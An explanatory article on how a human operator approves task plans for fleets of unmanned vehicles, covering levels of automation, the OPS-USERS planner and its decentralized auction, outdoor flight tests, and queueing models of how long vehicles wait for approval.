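# Human approval of task plans for fleets of autonomous vehicles: when to release a plan

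## How one person supervises several autonomous vehicles

Human approval of task plans is a way of controlling a group of unmanned vehicles (aircraft, boats or ground vehicles with nobody aboard). Software called the planner works out what each vehicle should do next, and a person called the operator has to accept the plan before the vehicles act on it. An approval gate is the point that a plan cannot pass until the operator accepts it, and release means sending the accepted plan to the vehicles. Much of the research comes from military projects, but the same arrangement suits fire fighting, bridge inspection and rescue at sea.

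### Supervisory control

The operator of such a fleet exercises supervisory control instead of flying or steering the vehicles by hand. *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005) defines supervisory control as a process in which a person intermittently gives a computer commands and receives feedback from it, while the computer runs the machine or process. The paper lists five functions, which usually follow one another in a cycle. The operator plans a task, teaches the computer the plan by entering it, monitors the computer for errors, intervenes when the plan has finished or the computer needs help, and learns from the experience. When planning software drafts the plan, much of the operator's planning becomes judging that draft.

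Supervision is intermittent, so one person can supervise several machines at once. An air traffic controller can handle many aircraft because the pilots do the flying and the controller deals only with routes and conflicts between aircraft. The drawback is that the workload is uneven. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described a growing number of jobs that combined heavy responsibility with very little to do. With several vehicles, a quiet period can end suddenly when two or three of them need a decision in the same minute.

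How many vehicles one person can manage depends on which parts of the job the software has taken over. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) describes the control of an unmanned aircraft as a set of nested loops. The innermost loop keeps the aircraft in stable flight. The next handles navigation, which covers routes, arrival times and areas to avoid, and the outermost manages the mission and the sensors or other payload. The operator or the software must also monitor the aircraft's health throughout. If an inner loop fails, the outer ones fail with it, so an operator who has to fly one aircraft by hand has little attention left for its mission and even less for a second aircraft. In 2005 the Predator, a large American military drone, still had a crew of three in direct control. For one person to supervise several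 aircraft, the software has to take over flight and routine navigation, leaving the operator to manage the mission and its plans.

### A search along a coast

In an invented example, a small motor boat with two people aboard has failed to return to harbour. One operator at a rescue station has four vehicles: two fixed-wing drones, a rotor drone that can hover and carries an inflatable life raft, and an unmanned surface boat. There are ten tasks: searching six sectors of sea, checking two floating objects that passing ships have reported, inspecting a rocky inlet from low height, and holding a position off a headland to relay radio messages. A crewed rescue helicopter is working the same coast and flies to and from its base along a corridor that other aircraft must avoid.

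Dividing the ten tasks among the four vehicles is called task allocation. Even a problem of this size has too many possible plans to list on paper. If any vehicle can do any task, there are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 ways to share out the tasks. The order in which each vehicle does its tasks also matters, because it determines how far the vehicle travels. The ten tasks can be lined up in 10! = 3,628,800 orders, and each line can be cut into four parts, some possibly empty, in 286 ways, which gives a little over one billion ordered plans. In practice some vehicles cannot do some tasks (the surface boat cannot inspect the inlet from the air), and a good planner does not search every plan. A planning system can produce a plan for a problem of this size far faster than a person can read it. Cummings, How and colleagues (2011), in *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned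 Vehicle Control*, report that OPS-USERS, their experimental planning system, could produce plans for four vehicles and ten tasks in less than a second.

The first plan will not last the whole search. A ferry reports another piece of debris, a headwind drains a battery faster than expected, or the helicopter crew takes over a sector. The planner then replans, meaning it produces a new plan. If the system has an approval gate, the new plan waits there for approval, as the first one did.

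Suppose that one of these new plans gives the rocky inlet to a fixed-wing drone that has just finished a sector offshore. The shortest route there crosses the helicopter's corridor at the helicopter's altitude. The planner has no record of the corridor because the helicopter joined the search after the operator entered the areas to avoid. The planner scores the plan well because the drone reaches the inlet early and wastes little battery. The operator has heard the helicopter crew on the radio and could recognize the conflict.

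### What the operator approves

Whether an operator notices a problem with a plan depends first on what they see when asked to approve it. "Approving a plan" can mean accepting a goal, a list of tasks, an assignment of tasks to vehicles, or a single action.

| What the operator approves | In the coastal search | What the software still decides |
|---|---|---|
| A goal | Find the boat, starting with the waters close to shore | The tasks, the vehicles, the routes and the timing |
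| A list of tasks | The ten tasks, with the inlet marked as urgent | Which vehicle does each task, when, and by what route |
| An assignment | A named drone inspects the inlet and then the nearer object | How to fly it, and the route too, unless the plan includes one |
| A single act | Drop the life raft here, now | How to carry out the drop |

Researchers have built systems with the approval gate at each of these levels. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues cite a goal-level example, a demonstration by Lewis and colleagues in which one operator gave high-level goals to a group of search munitions, flying weapons that look for their own targets. The munitions allocated each job among themselves to whichever was best placed to do it. Lewis and colleagues judged that one person could handle up to eight munitions, assuming capabilities that were not yet in service.

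In OPS-USERS, the operator approves which tasks are in the plan but not which vehicle does them. After release, the vehicles may swap tasks without the operator's approval. Cummings and colleagues chose this because the vehicles can repair a plan faster by communicating with each other than by waiting for a person, and can keep working when the radio link to the ground fails. For weapon release, in addition to approving the plan, the operator must confirm that the target is hostile and approve the launch. A design by Dunlap and colleagues for unmanned combat aircraft, which Cummings, Bruni and colleagues also describe, requires the operator to approve more detail. The software proposes targets for particular aircraft and can also propose routes. The operator accepts the proposal, rejects it or submits an alternative.

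An approval that covers more detail can stop more errors, but it needs renewing sooner. In the example of the drone in the helicopter's corridor, an operator who approves only the list of tasks sees "inspect the inlet", which is sensible, and says yes. The danger comes from combining that task with that drone and that route, so the operator has a chance to notice it only if the gate shows assignments and routes. Such a gate puts four routes and ten tasks on the screen instead of a short list. It also opens more often, because every swap between two vehicles changes what the operator agreed to, whereas a list of tasks remains valid after a swap.

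### The ten levels of automation

The usual ten-level scale for describing how much a computer may do without a person comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of the remote control of undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms. In the condensed version that Mitchell and colleagues reproduce, the computer gives no help at level 1, offers a complete set of alternatives at level 2, and narrows them to a few at level 3. At level 8 it acts and informs the person only if asked, at level 9 it informs the person only if it decides to, and at level 10 it does everything itself and ignores the person. Approval is at issue in levels 4 to 7, which are easiest to tell apart by what happens if the operator does nothing.

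At level 4 the computer suggests one course of action and leaves the rest to the operator. In the coastal search, the planner would display its best plan and the operator would enter the new routes into each vehicle by hand. At level 5 the computer carries out the plan itself once the operator approves it. At both levels, nothing changes if the operator is busy. Level 5 saves a good deal of labour when there are four vehicles to redirect. It also removes a check, because the operator no longer has to look at each route to enter it and can approve the plan without reading it.

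At level 6, by contrast, the computer announces the plan and carries it out unless the operator vetoes it within a limited time. At level 7 the computer carries out the plan at once and must tell the operator afterwards, so the operator can correct the plan but not stop it from starting. For much of the coastal search a correction would be enough, because a drone that has set off for the wrong sector can turn round. It would not help if the life raft fell in the wrong place, because nobody can put it back.

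Each level on this scale describes one kind of decision, so a designer has to choose a level for each kind separately rather than one for the whole fleet. In OPS-USERS, for example, the operator must approve the task list, which is level 5, but the vehicles swap tasks and schedule their own refuelling without approval.

### Consent and exception

Under management by consent, the system acts only after the operator approves, while under management by exception it acts unless the operator objects within a set time. Mitchell and colleagues match these to levels 5 and 6, respectively. The Airbus A320 airliner provides an everyday example of management by consent, since its flight computer does not start a programmed descent from cruising altitude until a pilot enables it.

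Some works use "exception" more loosely. *Automation management strategies pilot preferences and operational experiences*, a survey of 206 airline pilots, uses it to mean that the automation can start actions on its own, which would also include level 7. The pilots strongly preferred consent, mainly because it gave them control. Their preference moved towards exception when time was short, workload was high, or the task was not critical. These are opinions rather than measurements of who flew better (experiments with unmanned vehicles have compared the two directly), but it is reasonable that people are more willing to let a machine go ahead when responding is a burden and a mistake would do little harm. The choice is difficult when responding is a burden but a mistake would be serious.

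Exception saves the most time when the operator is busy, which is also when it offers the least protection. Suppose the operator of the coastal search needs 20 seconds to review a plan and has 30 seconds to veto it. If the operator is free when the plan arrives, it goes out after 20 seconds under consent and after 30 under exception, unless the design also has a button for accepting early. If the operator is instead on the radio to the helicopter crew for the first three minutes, the plan goes out after 200 seconds under consent. Under exception it still goes out after 30 seconds, although nobody has read it.

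### Holding a plan and releasing it

Both delay and haste have caused damage in practice. Mitchell and colleagues note that a ground robot clearing mines can often wait for a person without much harm, but waiting can be extremely hazardous for aircraft and underwater vehicles that have to meet arrival times and avoid moving threats. They attribute the loss of a Predator in Bosnia in 1999 to such a delay. Ice formed on the aircraft, the unusual situation added to the crew's workload, and the aircraft went too long without the attention it needed. The accident did not involve a plan awaiting approval, so it is evidence about slow human responses in general, but requiring approval adds another point where a slow response can occur.

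The loss would be less dramatic in the coastal search. A drone that circles for two minutes at 25 metres per second while waiting for approval wastes three kilometres of flight. If its camera covers a strip 400 metres wide, it could have searched 1.2 square kilometres of sea in that time, and a boat drifting at one metre per second has moved 120 metres. The drone would waste less if it continued its old plan while the new one awaited approval, provided the old plan was still worth flying.

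Releasing a plan without review can be worse. During the 2003 war in Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air defence system shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people. The system fired unless its operators vetoed the engagement, which they had about 15 seconds to do. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues add that the displays were confusing and often wrong, and that the operators admitted they lacked training on a very complex system. A longer countdown would not have fixed the displays or the training, and operators who had to approve each engagement might have relied on the same bad display and said yes. The University of York advises in its guidance on human control of autonomous systems that people can override a machine only where they have the time, knowledge and skills to do so. It adds that people can also exercise control earlier, by assessing a system before anyone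 uses it.

A designer therefore has to decide, for each kind of plan, whether the harm a review is likely to prevent outweighs what the vehicles lose by waiting. In the coastal search, a two-minute delay is worthwhile if it keeps a drone away from a crewed helicopter, but not if the plan only changes the order of two empty sectors. The operator cannot tell which kind of plan has arrived until they have looked at it, and by then the vehicles have already waited.

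## An approval gate inside a task planner, step by step

OPS-USERS is a useful example of an approval gate because its designers described nearly every step a plan goes through. Cummings and colleagues built it for a military mission in which unmanned vehicles search an area of land and water for moving targets, track the ones they find and attack those that prove hostile. Their four vehicles were a fixed-wing drone, a rotor drone, an unmanned boat and an armed drone.

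### From a new task to a released plan

Each vehicle carries a module that plans its tasks and path and exchanges messages with the modules on the other vehicles. On the ground, a program called the central mission manager runs its own copy of the task planner, using the positions, fuel levels and target estimates that the vehicles send back. It works out whether the fleet could carry out a given set of tasks and how good the resulting plan would be, so the operator can judge the plan before any vehicle changes course.

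Suppose the rotor drone detects a boat. The operator looks at the sensor information, labels the boat friendly, hostile or unknown, and gives it a high, medium or low priority. If the operator chooses "unknown" and "medium", the system creates a task to track the boat. The vehicles do not receive the task yet, because the central mission manager first has to find a plan that includes it. In the original version, a plan scored well if it assigned many tasks, with high-priority tasks counting for more, and lost little time switching tasks between vehicles, according to *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm* (Clare, Cummings and colleagues, 2012).

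When a new plan's predicted score is at least 10% higher than the current plan's, a "replan" button beside the map turns green and flashes. If the current plan scores 200, the button lights up at 220. Without a threshold, even a 1% gain would trigger the button and interrupt the operator. Clare and colleagues used a later version with a 5% threshold. In both versions, the operator can also press the button at any time. The threshold limits interruptions but does not check safety, since a plan can score 30% better and still send a drone through occupied airspace that is missing from the planner's data.

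Pressing the button opens the schedule comparison tool, which shows three plans as coloured shapes. The grey shape on the left is the current schedule, which the vehicles are carrying out. The green shape on the right is the planner's latest proposed schedule. The blue shape between them is the working schedule, which starts as a copy of the proposal and changes as the operator edits it. Each shape contains a grid showing how much of the area the vehicles should be able to search, and a ladder showing what percentage of the high-, medium- and low-priority tasks the plan assigns. The fullest shape is the plan the planner scores as best, so the operator can compare the three at a glance without having to remember several numbers.

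The operator can then ask "what if" questions. If the proposal tracks the boat but leaves out a search of the north-east corner, the operator drags that search into a triangle in the middle of the screen. The planner tries to build a schedule that includes it, and the blue shape changes to show the result. If the vehicles lack the time or fuel, or are needed for higher-priority tasks, the search moves back out of the triangle. The operator can try several changes this way before any of them affects a vehicle.

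To finish, the operator accepts the blue schedule, accepts the green one, or cancels and leaves the grey one in force. If the operator accepts a schedule, the central mission manager releases it by sending the approved tasks to the vehicles. The release contains only tasks, such as "track this boat" and "search this corner". The vehicles then hold an auction to decide which vehicle does each task.

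### How the vehicles share out the tasks

The auction follows the consensus-based bundle algorithm, which *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation* (Choi, Brunet and How, 2009) introduced for fleets without a central auctioneer. The algorithm is still in use, and *Consensus Based Task Allocation for Angles-Only Local Catalog Maintenance of Satellite Systems* (2026) applies it to satellites. A vehicle's bid on a task is the amount by which the task would raise the score of that vehicle's plan. A bundle is the list of tasks a vehicle has picked so far, in the order it picked them.

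The vehicles alternate between two phases. In the first, each vehicle fills its bundle on its own, repeatedly adding the task that brings the largest gain and skipping any task for which it knows of a higher bid. It stops when no worthwhile task remains or the bundle reaches a set length. In the second phase, neighbouring vehicles exchange bids and each task goes to the highest bidder. A vehicle that loses a task drops it and every task it added afterwards, because it calculated those later bids assuming it would do the lost task. It then fills its bundle again. The vehicles need to share only their bids, not the position and fuel data used to calculate them.

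Two drones from the coastal search can serve as an example. The operator has released three tasks: inspect the inlet, check a floating object and search a sector. Each drone starts from these invented scores:

| | Inlet | Object | Sector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone A | 50 | 44 | 40 |
| Drone B | 56 | 30 | 38 |

A drone gets to its second task later than its first, so in this example each bid is the score in the table minus 10 points for every task already in the bundle. The auction then runs as follows:

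| Round | Drone A's bids | Drone B's bids | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Inlet 50, object 34, sector 20 | Inlet 56, sector 28, object 10 | B wins the inlet and the sector, A wins the object |
| 2 | Object 44, sector 30 | Inlet 56, sector 28 | A takes the sector from B |
| 3 | Object 44, sector 30 | Inlet 56 | Nothing changes, and the auction ends |

Both drones put the inlet first in their bundles, and B outbids A for it. A therefore has to drop all three of its tasks, including the object it had just won. B loses only the last task in its bundle and keeps the other two. In round 2, A starts with an empty bundle. The object is now worth its full 44 points to A, and the sector is worth 30 as a second task, which beats B's 28. After losing the sector, B could offer at most 28 for it and 20 for the object, so it wins neither.

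The final plan scores 44 + 30 + 56 = 130, the highest total of the eight possible ways to divide the three tasks. The algorithm does not always find the best division. If the object were removed and A's score for the sector were reduced to 5, B would win both remaining tasks for a total of 56 + 28 = 84, but giving A the inlet and B the sector would score 50 + 38 = 88. The algorithm misses this better plan because no single bid includes both B's 6-point lead over A on the inlet and the 10-point drop in B's score for the sector once it has the inlet.

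Choi and colleagues proved that the auction ends with no task assigned twice and that the final score cannot fall below a certain bound. The proof requires that taking on one task never make another more valuable to the same vehicle. The 10-point deduction meets this condition, but a score that counts fuel may not. Once a drone is flying to the sector, reaching an object beside it takes almost no extra fuel, so the drone bids more for the object. If the drone then loses the sector, its bid for the object was too high, and the vehicles may keep revising their bids without reaching agreement. *Distributed Observation Scheduling and Sensor Fusion For Large Agile Constellations* (2026), which divides observations among satellites, handles such scores by adjusting the bids so that the satellites can still agree.

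The vehicles also need a network in which a message from any one of them can reach every other, directly or through another vehicle. Radios at sea or among hills will lose some messages. *Bundle Length Tradeoffs in Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communications* (Lott and Honary, 2026) measures the effect in simulations of four robots visiting ten targets on a grid. The robots used a version of the algorithm in which they do not wait for one another between rounds. With perfect communication, raising the maximum bundle from one task to twelve cut the team's total travel by 19%, but the last robot finished 46% later because fewer robots did more of the work. When the network lost a quarter of all messages, the best maximum for total travel fell from twelve tasks to two. Robots that kept the long bundles travelled 14% farther than with short ones, probably because they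 held on to tasks that others had already won.

Message loss also affects the forecast score the operator sees at the gate. The central mission manager plans for the whole fleet on one computer, without exchanging bids by radio, so its forecast is likely to be too high when the vehicles' radio links are poor.

### What the approval covers

In the example, the operator approved three tasks and nothing else. The ground planner has to work out an assignment before it can draw its shapes, but Kopeikin (2012), in *Dynamic Mission Planning for Communication Control in Multiple Unmanned Aircraft Teams*, describes that assignment as a prediction of what the vehicles will do, and the real one may differ. Clare and colleagues also describe the score on the display as a prediction, since it depends on the bids the planner predicts the vehicles will make.

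The assignment can also change later. Suppose drone B meets a headwind and its score for the inlet falls from 56 to 46. If the drones run the auction again, A wins the inlet and the object, and B is left with the sector. Two of the three tasks have then moved to a different drone without a new approval. The new assignment scores 122, while keeping the old one would score 120. That gain of less than 2% is too small to light up the replan button, but it is enough to make the drones swap tasks.

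The operator can only indirectly influence which vehicle does which task. According to Clare and colleagues, operators could never assign a task to a particular vehicle. An operator who disliked the vehicles' search pattern could create a search task in the neglected area, with a priority and a time window, and the auction would reassign the fleet's tasks to fit it in. This works well for sending vehicles to a place but badly for keeping one vehicle away from it. In the coastal search, the operator could not assign the inlet to the rotor drone to keep the fixed-wing drone out of the helicopter's corridor. They could leave the inlet out of the plan until the helicopter had gone, but this would also delay the inspection.

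Clare and colleagues gave operators some control earlier in the process by letting them change how the planner scored plans during the mission. Operators could mark any of five aims as important: covering new area, carrying out the searches they had requested, tracking targets, destroying hostile targets and saving fuel. A marked aim had a weight of 1 in the score and an unmarked one 0.05, so unmarked aims still counted slightly. However, destroying hostile targets had a weight of zero unless the operator marked it. Even a small weight might have led the planner to schedule an attack that nobody had asked for.

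The separate approval for weapon release comes after the auction. By then the armed drone is near the target, and the operator is judging one drone and one target in a known place. OPS-USERS therefore has a broad gate before assignment and a narrow one after it. The same arrangement would suit the life raft in the coastal search. The operator would approve "deliver the raft" as part of the plan, the rotor drone would fly to the spot, and the operator would check its camera picture before allowing the drop. The operator could do other work during the flight, so the drone would have to wait only for the final check.

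### What the vehicles do in the meantime

While a new task waits for approval, the vehicles continue with their current plan. A vehicle with time to spare before its next task either loiters near its last task or searches, whichever the operator chose for it before the mission. A searching vehicle looks four waypoints ahead for the path most likely to reveal new targets and recalculates that path every second. The calculation gives no credit for ground that another vehicle is about to cover, so that two vehicles don't search the same patch.

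A delay at the gate can therefore lead to extra searching. Cummings and colleagues think this is why the planner, when its operator accepted everything, covered more ground if the gaps between plans were longer. But the extra searching doesn't help with the task awaiting approval. While the tracking task in the earlier example waits, the boat keeps moving and the system's estimate of its position becomes less certain, especially quickly if the boat was last seen moving fast. When the uncertainty becomes too large, the system counts the boat as lost, and the vehicles have to find it again.

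### Placing the gate after assignment

The gate could instead come after the auction. The vehicles would divide up the tasks and choose their routes, then wait while the operator read the result. The operator could then notice a route like the one through the helicopter's corridor.

The time an operator needs to read a plan grows with the fleet. At ten seconds per route, four routes take 40 seconds. OFFSET, a programme of the American defence research agency DARPA, considered teams of up to 250 air and ground robots. Their routes would take nearly 42 minutes to read at the same pace, and the first would be long out of date before the operator reached the last. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating mission-critical engineering and operations, argues more generally that a person working through a team of aircraft one by one cannot choose routes, resolve collisions, assign objectives and restore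 radio links before the situation changes again. It proposes that people should set the aims and limits, deal with exceptions and authorize actions, while the aircraft handle whatever is urgent. It cites another DARPA programme, CODE, in which one commander supervised several cooperating aircraft, in some trials without communications or GPS.

The argument is strong against steering a large team by hand, but approving four routes every few minutes is much less work, and an operator could manage it for a small fleet. The bigger problem is that every swap would need a new approval. In the headwind example, the operator would have to approve the plan again for a gain of two points.

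An operator can also deal with some bad routes without reading them all. If the operator can mark the corridor on the map as an area to avoid, this corrects every later plan as well as the current one, which rejecting a single route does not do. A gate before assignment is then enough for that danger. Reviewing routes is most useful for dangers that the operator would recognize on seeing the route but would not have thought to enter beforehand.

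### The outdoor flight tests

The developers later tried the system outdoors with three small quadrotors and one fixed-wing aircraft, in an area 400 metres square. The mission was to clear the way for a cargo drone. The fixed-wing aircraft, standing in for an armed drone, scouted the ground around a delivery point, and two of the quadrotors inspected whatever it found. The operator identified the targets and approved simulated strikes on the hostile ones. When the operator judged the area safe, the third quadrotor flew in as the cargo drone. *Flight testing a heterogeneous multi-UAV system with human supervision* (2012) reports that 13 of the 14 trials achieved their objectives, and Kopeikin attributes the one failure to a software error that the team then fixed.

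The success rate depended heavily on people other than the operator. Safety pilots flew the take-offs and landings by hand, and a second person monitored the health of the aircraft because the operator could not do that as well as run the mission. The operator also had two controls that were not part of the approval gate. "Pause" held an aircraft in place and temporarily removed it from the auction, and "disable" removed it permanently. Operators needed these controls 17 times over the 14 missions, mostly because an aircraft strayed from its altitude or waypoints or had poor communications. Kopeikin judges that any one of these 17 problems would otherwise have ended a mission. The tests were also less demanding for the auction because bids did not have to travel between aircraft by radio. The aircraft were too small to carry the planning computers, which stayed in a van on the ground.

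In the tests, the median time from a task's creation to its assignment was 12 seconds, with a range from 3 to 350. The planning algorithm generally settled within one second. Nearly all the longer delays occurred because no aircraft was free or because the operator had not requested a plan, sometimes having forgotten to. Operators were busy only 23% of the time on average, so overload does not explain the forgetting. The median time until an aircraft started the task was 58 seconds, including the flight to reach it.

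Some of this waiting occurred because the team planned only one task ahead for each aircraft, since scouting and tracking have no fixed length. The operator had to request another plan each time an aircraft finished a task, and an aircraft that finished a short task sat idle until they did. A longer schedule would have given it something to do next, but would have relied on guesses about when each task would end.

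The planner's most serious problem was repeated reassignment, which Kopeikin calls churning. The planner modelled battery voltage as falling at a steady rate, but in flight it dropped suddenly, levelled off and sometimes rose again, depending on the wind and the aircraft's manoeuvres. An aircraft would take a task, appear to run short of power and hand the task to another aircraft, then appear to recover and win it back. This once went on for more than three minutes, during which the aircraft involved achieved nothing. Aircraft also switched back and forth between different ways of flying around each other, but those episodes ended on their own and did less harm.

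Kopeikin compares a mission that suffered from churning with a later one flown after the team had fixed the problem. In the earlier mission, the system took nearly five times as long to assign tasks and 58% longer to start them. The quadrotors tracked targets for 55% of the required time in the earlier mission and 85% in the later one. In each mission's busiest minute, the operator was occupied 76% of the time in the earlier mission and 45% in the later one. The earlier mission also had three failures to follow waypoints and lost one of its two observation quadrotors, so churning was not the only cause of these differences.

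The approval gate didn't stop the churning because none of the reassignments needed approval. The operator had to notice the odd behaviour on the map and pause one of the aircraft. A gate after assignment would have caught the first switch, but it might also have overwhelmed the operator with requests. Two screenshots in Kopeikin's thesis, four seconds apart, show the assignment before and after a switch. At that rate, three minutes of churning would have produced 45 requests for approval. The team solved the problem inside the planner by setting a voltage below which an aircraft had to recharge, whatever the auction offered it.

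## How long vehicles wait for an answer

A vehicle's wait time is the time it spends waiting for a human decision it needs. The length of a single review is not enough to predict this, because the operator may also be busy with something else or fail to notice the request.

### The three parts of a wait

Mitchell and colleagues divide a vehicle's waiting time by what the operator is doing meanwhile. Interaction wait time is the time the operator spends deciding about the waiting vehicle. Queue wait time is the time the operator spends on another vehicle first. The rest is wait time due to loss of situation awareness, when the operator has lost track of what is happening and does not realize that the vehicle needs anything.

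Suppose that in the coastal search each vehicle's new route needs its own approval, and each review takes 25 seconds. A fixed-wing drone sends a request at 10:00:00, and the surface boat sends one ten seconds later. The operator reviews the requests in that order. The fixed-wing drone waits 25 seconds, all for the review, and the boat waits 40 seconds, including 15 in the queue. The rotor drone sends a request at 10:00:20, but it appears on a screen that the operator does not look at until 10:03:00. The rotor drone therefore waits 160 seconds before the review and 185 seconds in total. Mitchell and colleagues' rule counts all 160 seconds as unnoticed, including the first 30, when the operator was busy, because the operator did not turn to the rotor drone as soon as they were free.

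Displaying the plan more clearly can shorten the review, and sending fewer requests can shorten the queue. Neither change would have shortened the rotor drone's wait much, because its operator did not know it was waiting.

In a review, the operator picks a vehicle, recalls what it was doing, works out what it should do next and enters the command. A planner that drafts the plan mostly saves time on the last two steps. An operator who has spent five minutes on the radio still has to catch up with the search before judging a plan. Mitchell and colleagues call this extra time a switching cost.

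### Fan-out

Fan-out is an estimate of how many vehicles one person can control:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a vehicle can go without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to restore that performance. If a drone can work alone for 240 seconds and then needs 60 seconds of attention, the operator can attend to four other drones before the first needs attention again. One operator can therefore handle 240 ÷ 60 + 1 = 5 drones, a number called the fan-out.

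This assumes that the drones need help one after another and that the operator always notices at once. Mitchell and colleagues correct the formula by adding the other two parts of waiting to the denominator:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + queue time + unnoticed time) + 1

If each drone also waits 20 seconds in the queue and 40 seconds for the operator to notice it, the fan-out falls to 240 ÷ 120 + 1 = 3. This correction is hard to use for prediction because the waits depend on the size of the fleet. For example, waits measured with three drones will be too short for a fleet of six.

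Published estimates of how many vehicles one operator can control vary with the amount of approval required. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* compares earlier studies and finds a limit of about four or five vehicles when the operator had to consent to mission decisions. The limit rose to between 8 and 12 when the software could act unless the operator objected. The missions also differed. The study with 12 vehicles used cruise missiles, which fly one way and leave the operator little to do except choose targets. Most of the studies also judged performance by expert observation instead of a common measure.

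Choosing the best fleet size can also involve a trade-off between objects collected and vehicles lost. In *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, by Crandall, Cummings and Nehme, 64 people directed two, four, six and eight simulated vehicles that fetched objects from a building. After eight minutes the building blew up, destroying any vehicle still inside. People collected more objects with each increase up to six vehicles, but not significantly more with eight. They also lost more vehicles with four than with two, and more with six or eight than with four. The right fleet size therefore depends on how many objects a lost vehicle is worth.

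Crandall and colleagues argue that neglect time and interaction time are too crude to predict such results. Their model adds the time an operator takes to choose the next vehicle and the likelihood of choosing each one. They took these figures from the experiment's logs and ran 5,000 simulated missions. The simulations closely matched the number of objects collected but slightly overestimated the losses in the larger teams.

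### A queue with one reviewer

Queueing theory gives a rough estimate of the wait at an approval gate. Suppose plans in the coastal search arrive at random, one operator reviews them in order of arrival, and a review takes 25 seconds on average. Utilisation, the share of time the operator is busy, is the mean review time divided by the mean time between plans. If a new plan arrives every 45 seconds on average, utilisation is 25 ÷ 45, or about 56%.

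A new plan has to wait for its own review and for the reviews of the plans ahead of it. The average number of plans at the gate equals the mean total wait divided by the mean time between arrivals. If W is the mean total wait, each new plan therefore finds W ÷ 45 plans ahead of it on average, and each of those takes another 25 seconds. This gives W = 25 + 25 × (W ÷ 45), or in general:

mean total wait = mean review time ÷ (1 − utilisation)

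| Average time between plans | Utilisation | Mean total wait | Time in the queue | Plans that wait over two minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 seconds | 21% | 32 seconds | 7 seconds | 2% |
| 45 seconds | 56% | 56 seconds | 31 seconds | 12% |
| 30 seconds | 83% | 150 seconds | 125 seconds | 45% |

When the gap between plans shrinks from 45 seconds to 30, plans arrive one and a half times as often but wait nearly three times as long. The operator's spare time falls from 44% to 17%, so a queue takes much longer to clear.

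Mitchell and colleagues cite earlier research that recommends keeping an operator busy for no more than 70% of the time. With 25-second reviews, an operator reaches that limit when a plan arrives every 36 seconds. The mean wait is then 83 seconds, more than three times the length of a review. Vehicles may therefore wait too long even when the operator's workload is acceptable.

### Where the queue model fails

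The formula assumes that review times vary widely, with many short reviews and a few long ones. If every review took exactly 25 seconds, the time in the queue would halve, and the mean total wait with a plan arriving every 30 seconds would be 88 seconds instead of 150. The formula also assumes that the queue has reached a steady state, which can take hours at 83% utilisation, so a half-hour search that begins with an empty queue will usually have shorter waits than those in the table.

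Other assumptions make the estimate too low. Plans often arrive in clusters, because one change in the wind can affect several vehicles. If three requests arrive together, they wait 25, 50 and 75 seconds, an average of 50, even if no others arrive for the next hour. The operator also has other work. If they need five seconds to find their place before each review, the time per plan rises to 30 seconds. With a plan every 45 seconds, the mean wait then rises from 56 seconds to 90. With a plan every 30 seconds, the operator has no spare time and the queue grows for as long as plans keep coming.

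The model also assumes that every plan needs its own answer. This suits separate requests from different vehicles, but not a gate like the one in OPS-USERS, which shows only the planner's latest proposal for the whole fleet. A newer proposal replaces the old one, so plans do not pile up. The tasks in them may still wait a long time, especially if the operator has to start the review again with each new proposal. (Experimenters have varied how often the planner prompts its operator.)

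Waits can be long even when the person answering is busy only a small share of the time on average. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates how busy one person would be if ten robots practised a task at the same time and sometimes needed rescuing. In one of its four tasks, a robot needed 42 seconds of help in 1,365 seconds of operation, so ten robots would occupy the person for 31% of the time. The figures for the other three tasks ranged from 8.5% to 24%. According to the paper, these averages put no limit on how many robots might call at once or how long they might wait.

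Simulations of hospital delivery robots in *A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots* (2026) show that waiting for human support can cancel the benefit of automation. Two robots waited an average of 1.86 or 2.80 minutes, depending on how the software dispatched them. Every robot fleet in the comparison had more late deliveries than human staff working without robots, mainly because of the support work and the queues it caused. The differences were small. In one case, two robots raised the share of late deliveries by 0.37 percentage points overall and 0.82 points for urgent ones.

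In the queue model, a free operator always turns to the next plan immediately. The model therefore leaves out requests that operators fail to notice, which is its most serious omission for an approval gate.

### The 2005 experiment at MIT

Mitchell and colleagues measured all three parts of waiting in an experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Twelve people each supervised four simulated aircraft that had to destroy 19 targets in 30 minutes and return to base. Nine were serving officers or members of an officer training corps, and all twelve received at least 90 minutes of training. The aircraft flew their planned routes automatically. Each target had a 10-second period for arming the weapon, followed by a 20-second period for firing it.

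Each person completed two sessions. One had seven events that required replanning, such as a new target, a new threat area or a failure that forced an aircraft to return. The other had 13, some of them in groups of two or three within a minute. Mitchell and colleagues also divided the participants among four levels of automation, with three people at each:

| Level on the ten-level scale | What the software did |
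|---|---|
| 1 | Listed routes, targets and deadlines in a text table |
| 2 | Showed the same information as a coloured timeline |
| 4 | Highlighted busy periods ahead on the timeline and suggested deadlines to postpone |
| 6 | Armed and fired the weapons automatically unless the operator vetoed it, with up to 30 seconds' notice |

The experimenters left out level 5, management by consent, because they considered it similar to levels 4 and 6, so the experiment did not directly test an approval gate. But at levels 1, 2 and 4, an aircraft that reached its target had to circle until the operator told it to arm and fire, much as a vehicle waits for approval.

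At least one aircraft was waiting 19% of the time, or an average of 346 seconds per 30-minute session. Unnoticed waits averaged 264 seconds per session, waits for a decision 82 seconds and waits in the queue 35 seconds. These add up to more than 346 seconds because different kinds of wait could overlap. Unnoticed waits made up 63% of waiting in the quieter sessions and 72% in the busier ones, while waits in the queue rose from 5% to 11%.

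Unnoticed waits ranged from 10 to 831 seconds across sessions. Sessions with long unnoticed waits had much lower performance scores, with a correlation of −0.89. The correlations were weaker for queueing (−0.59) and deciding (−0.26). Part of the link with unnoticed waits comes from the scoring, since a missed target lowered the score and added 30 seconds to the wait time.

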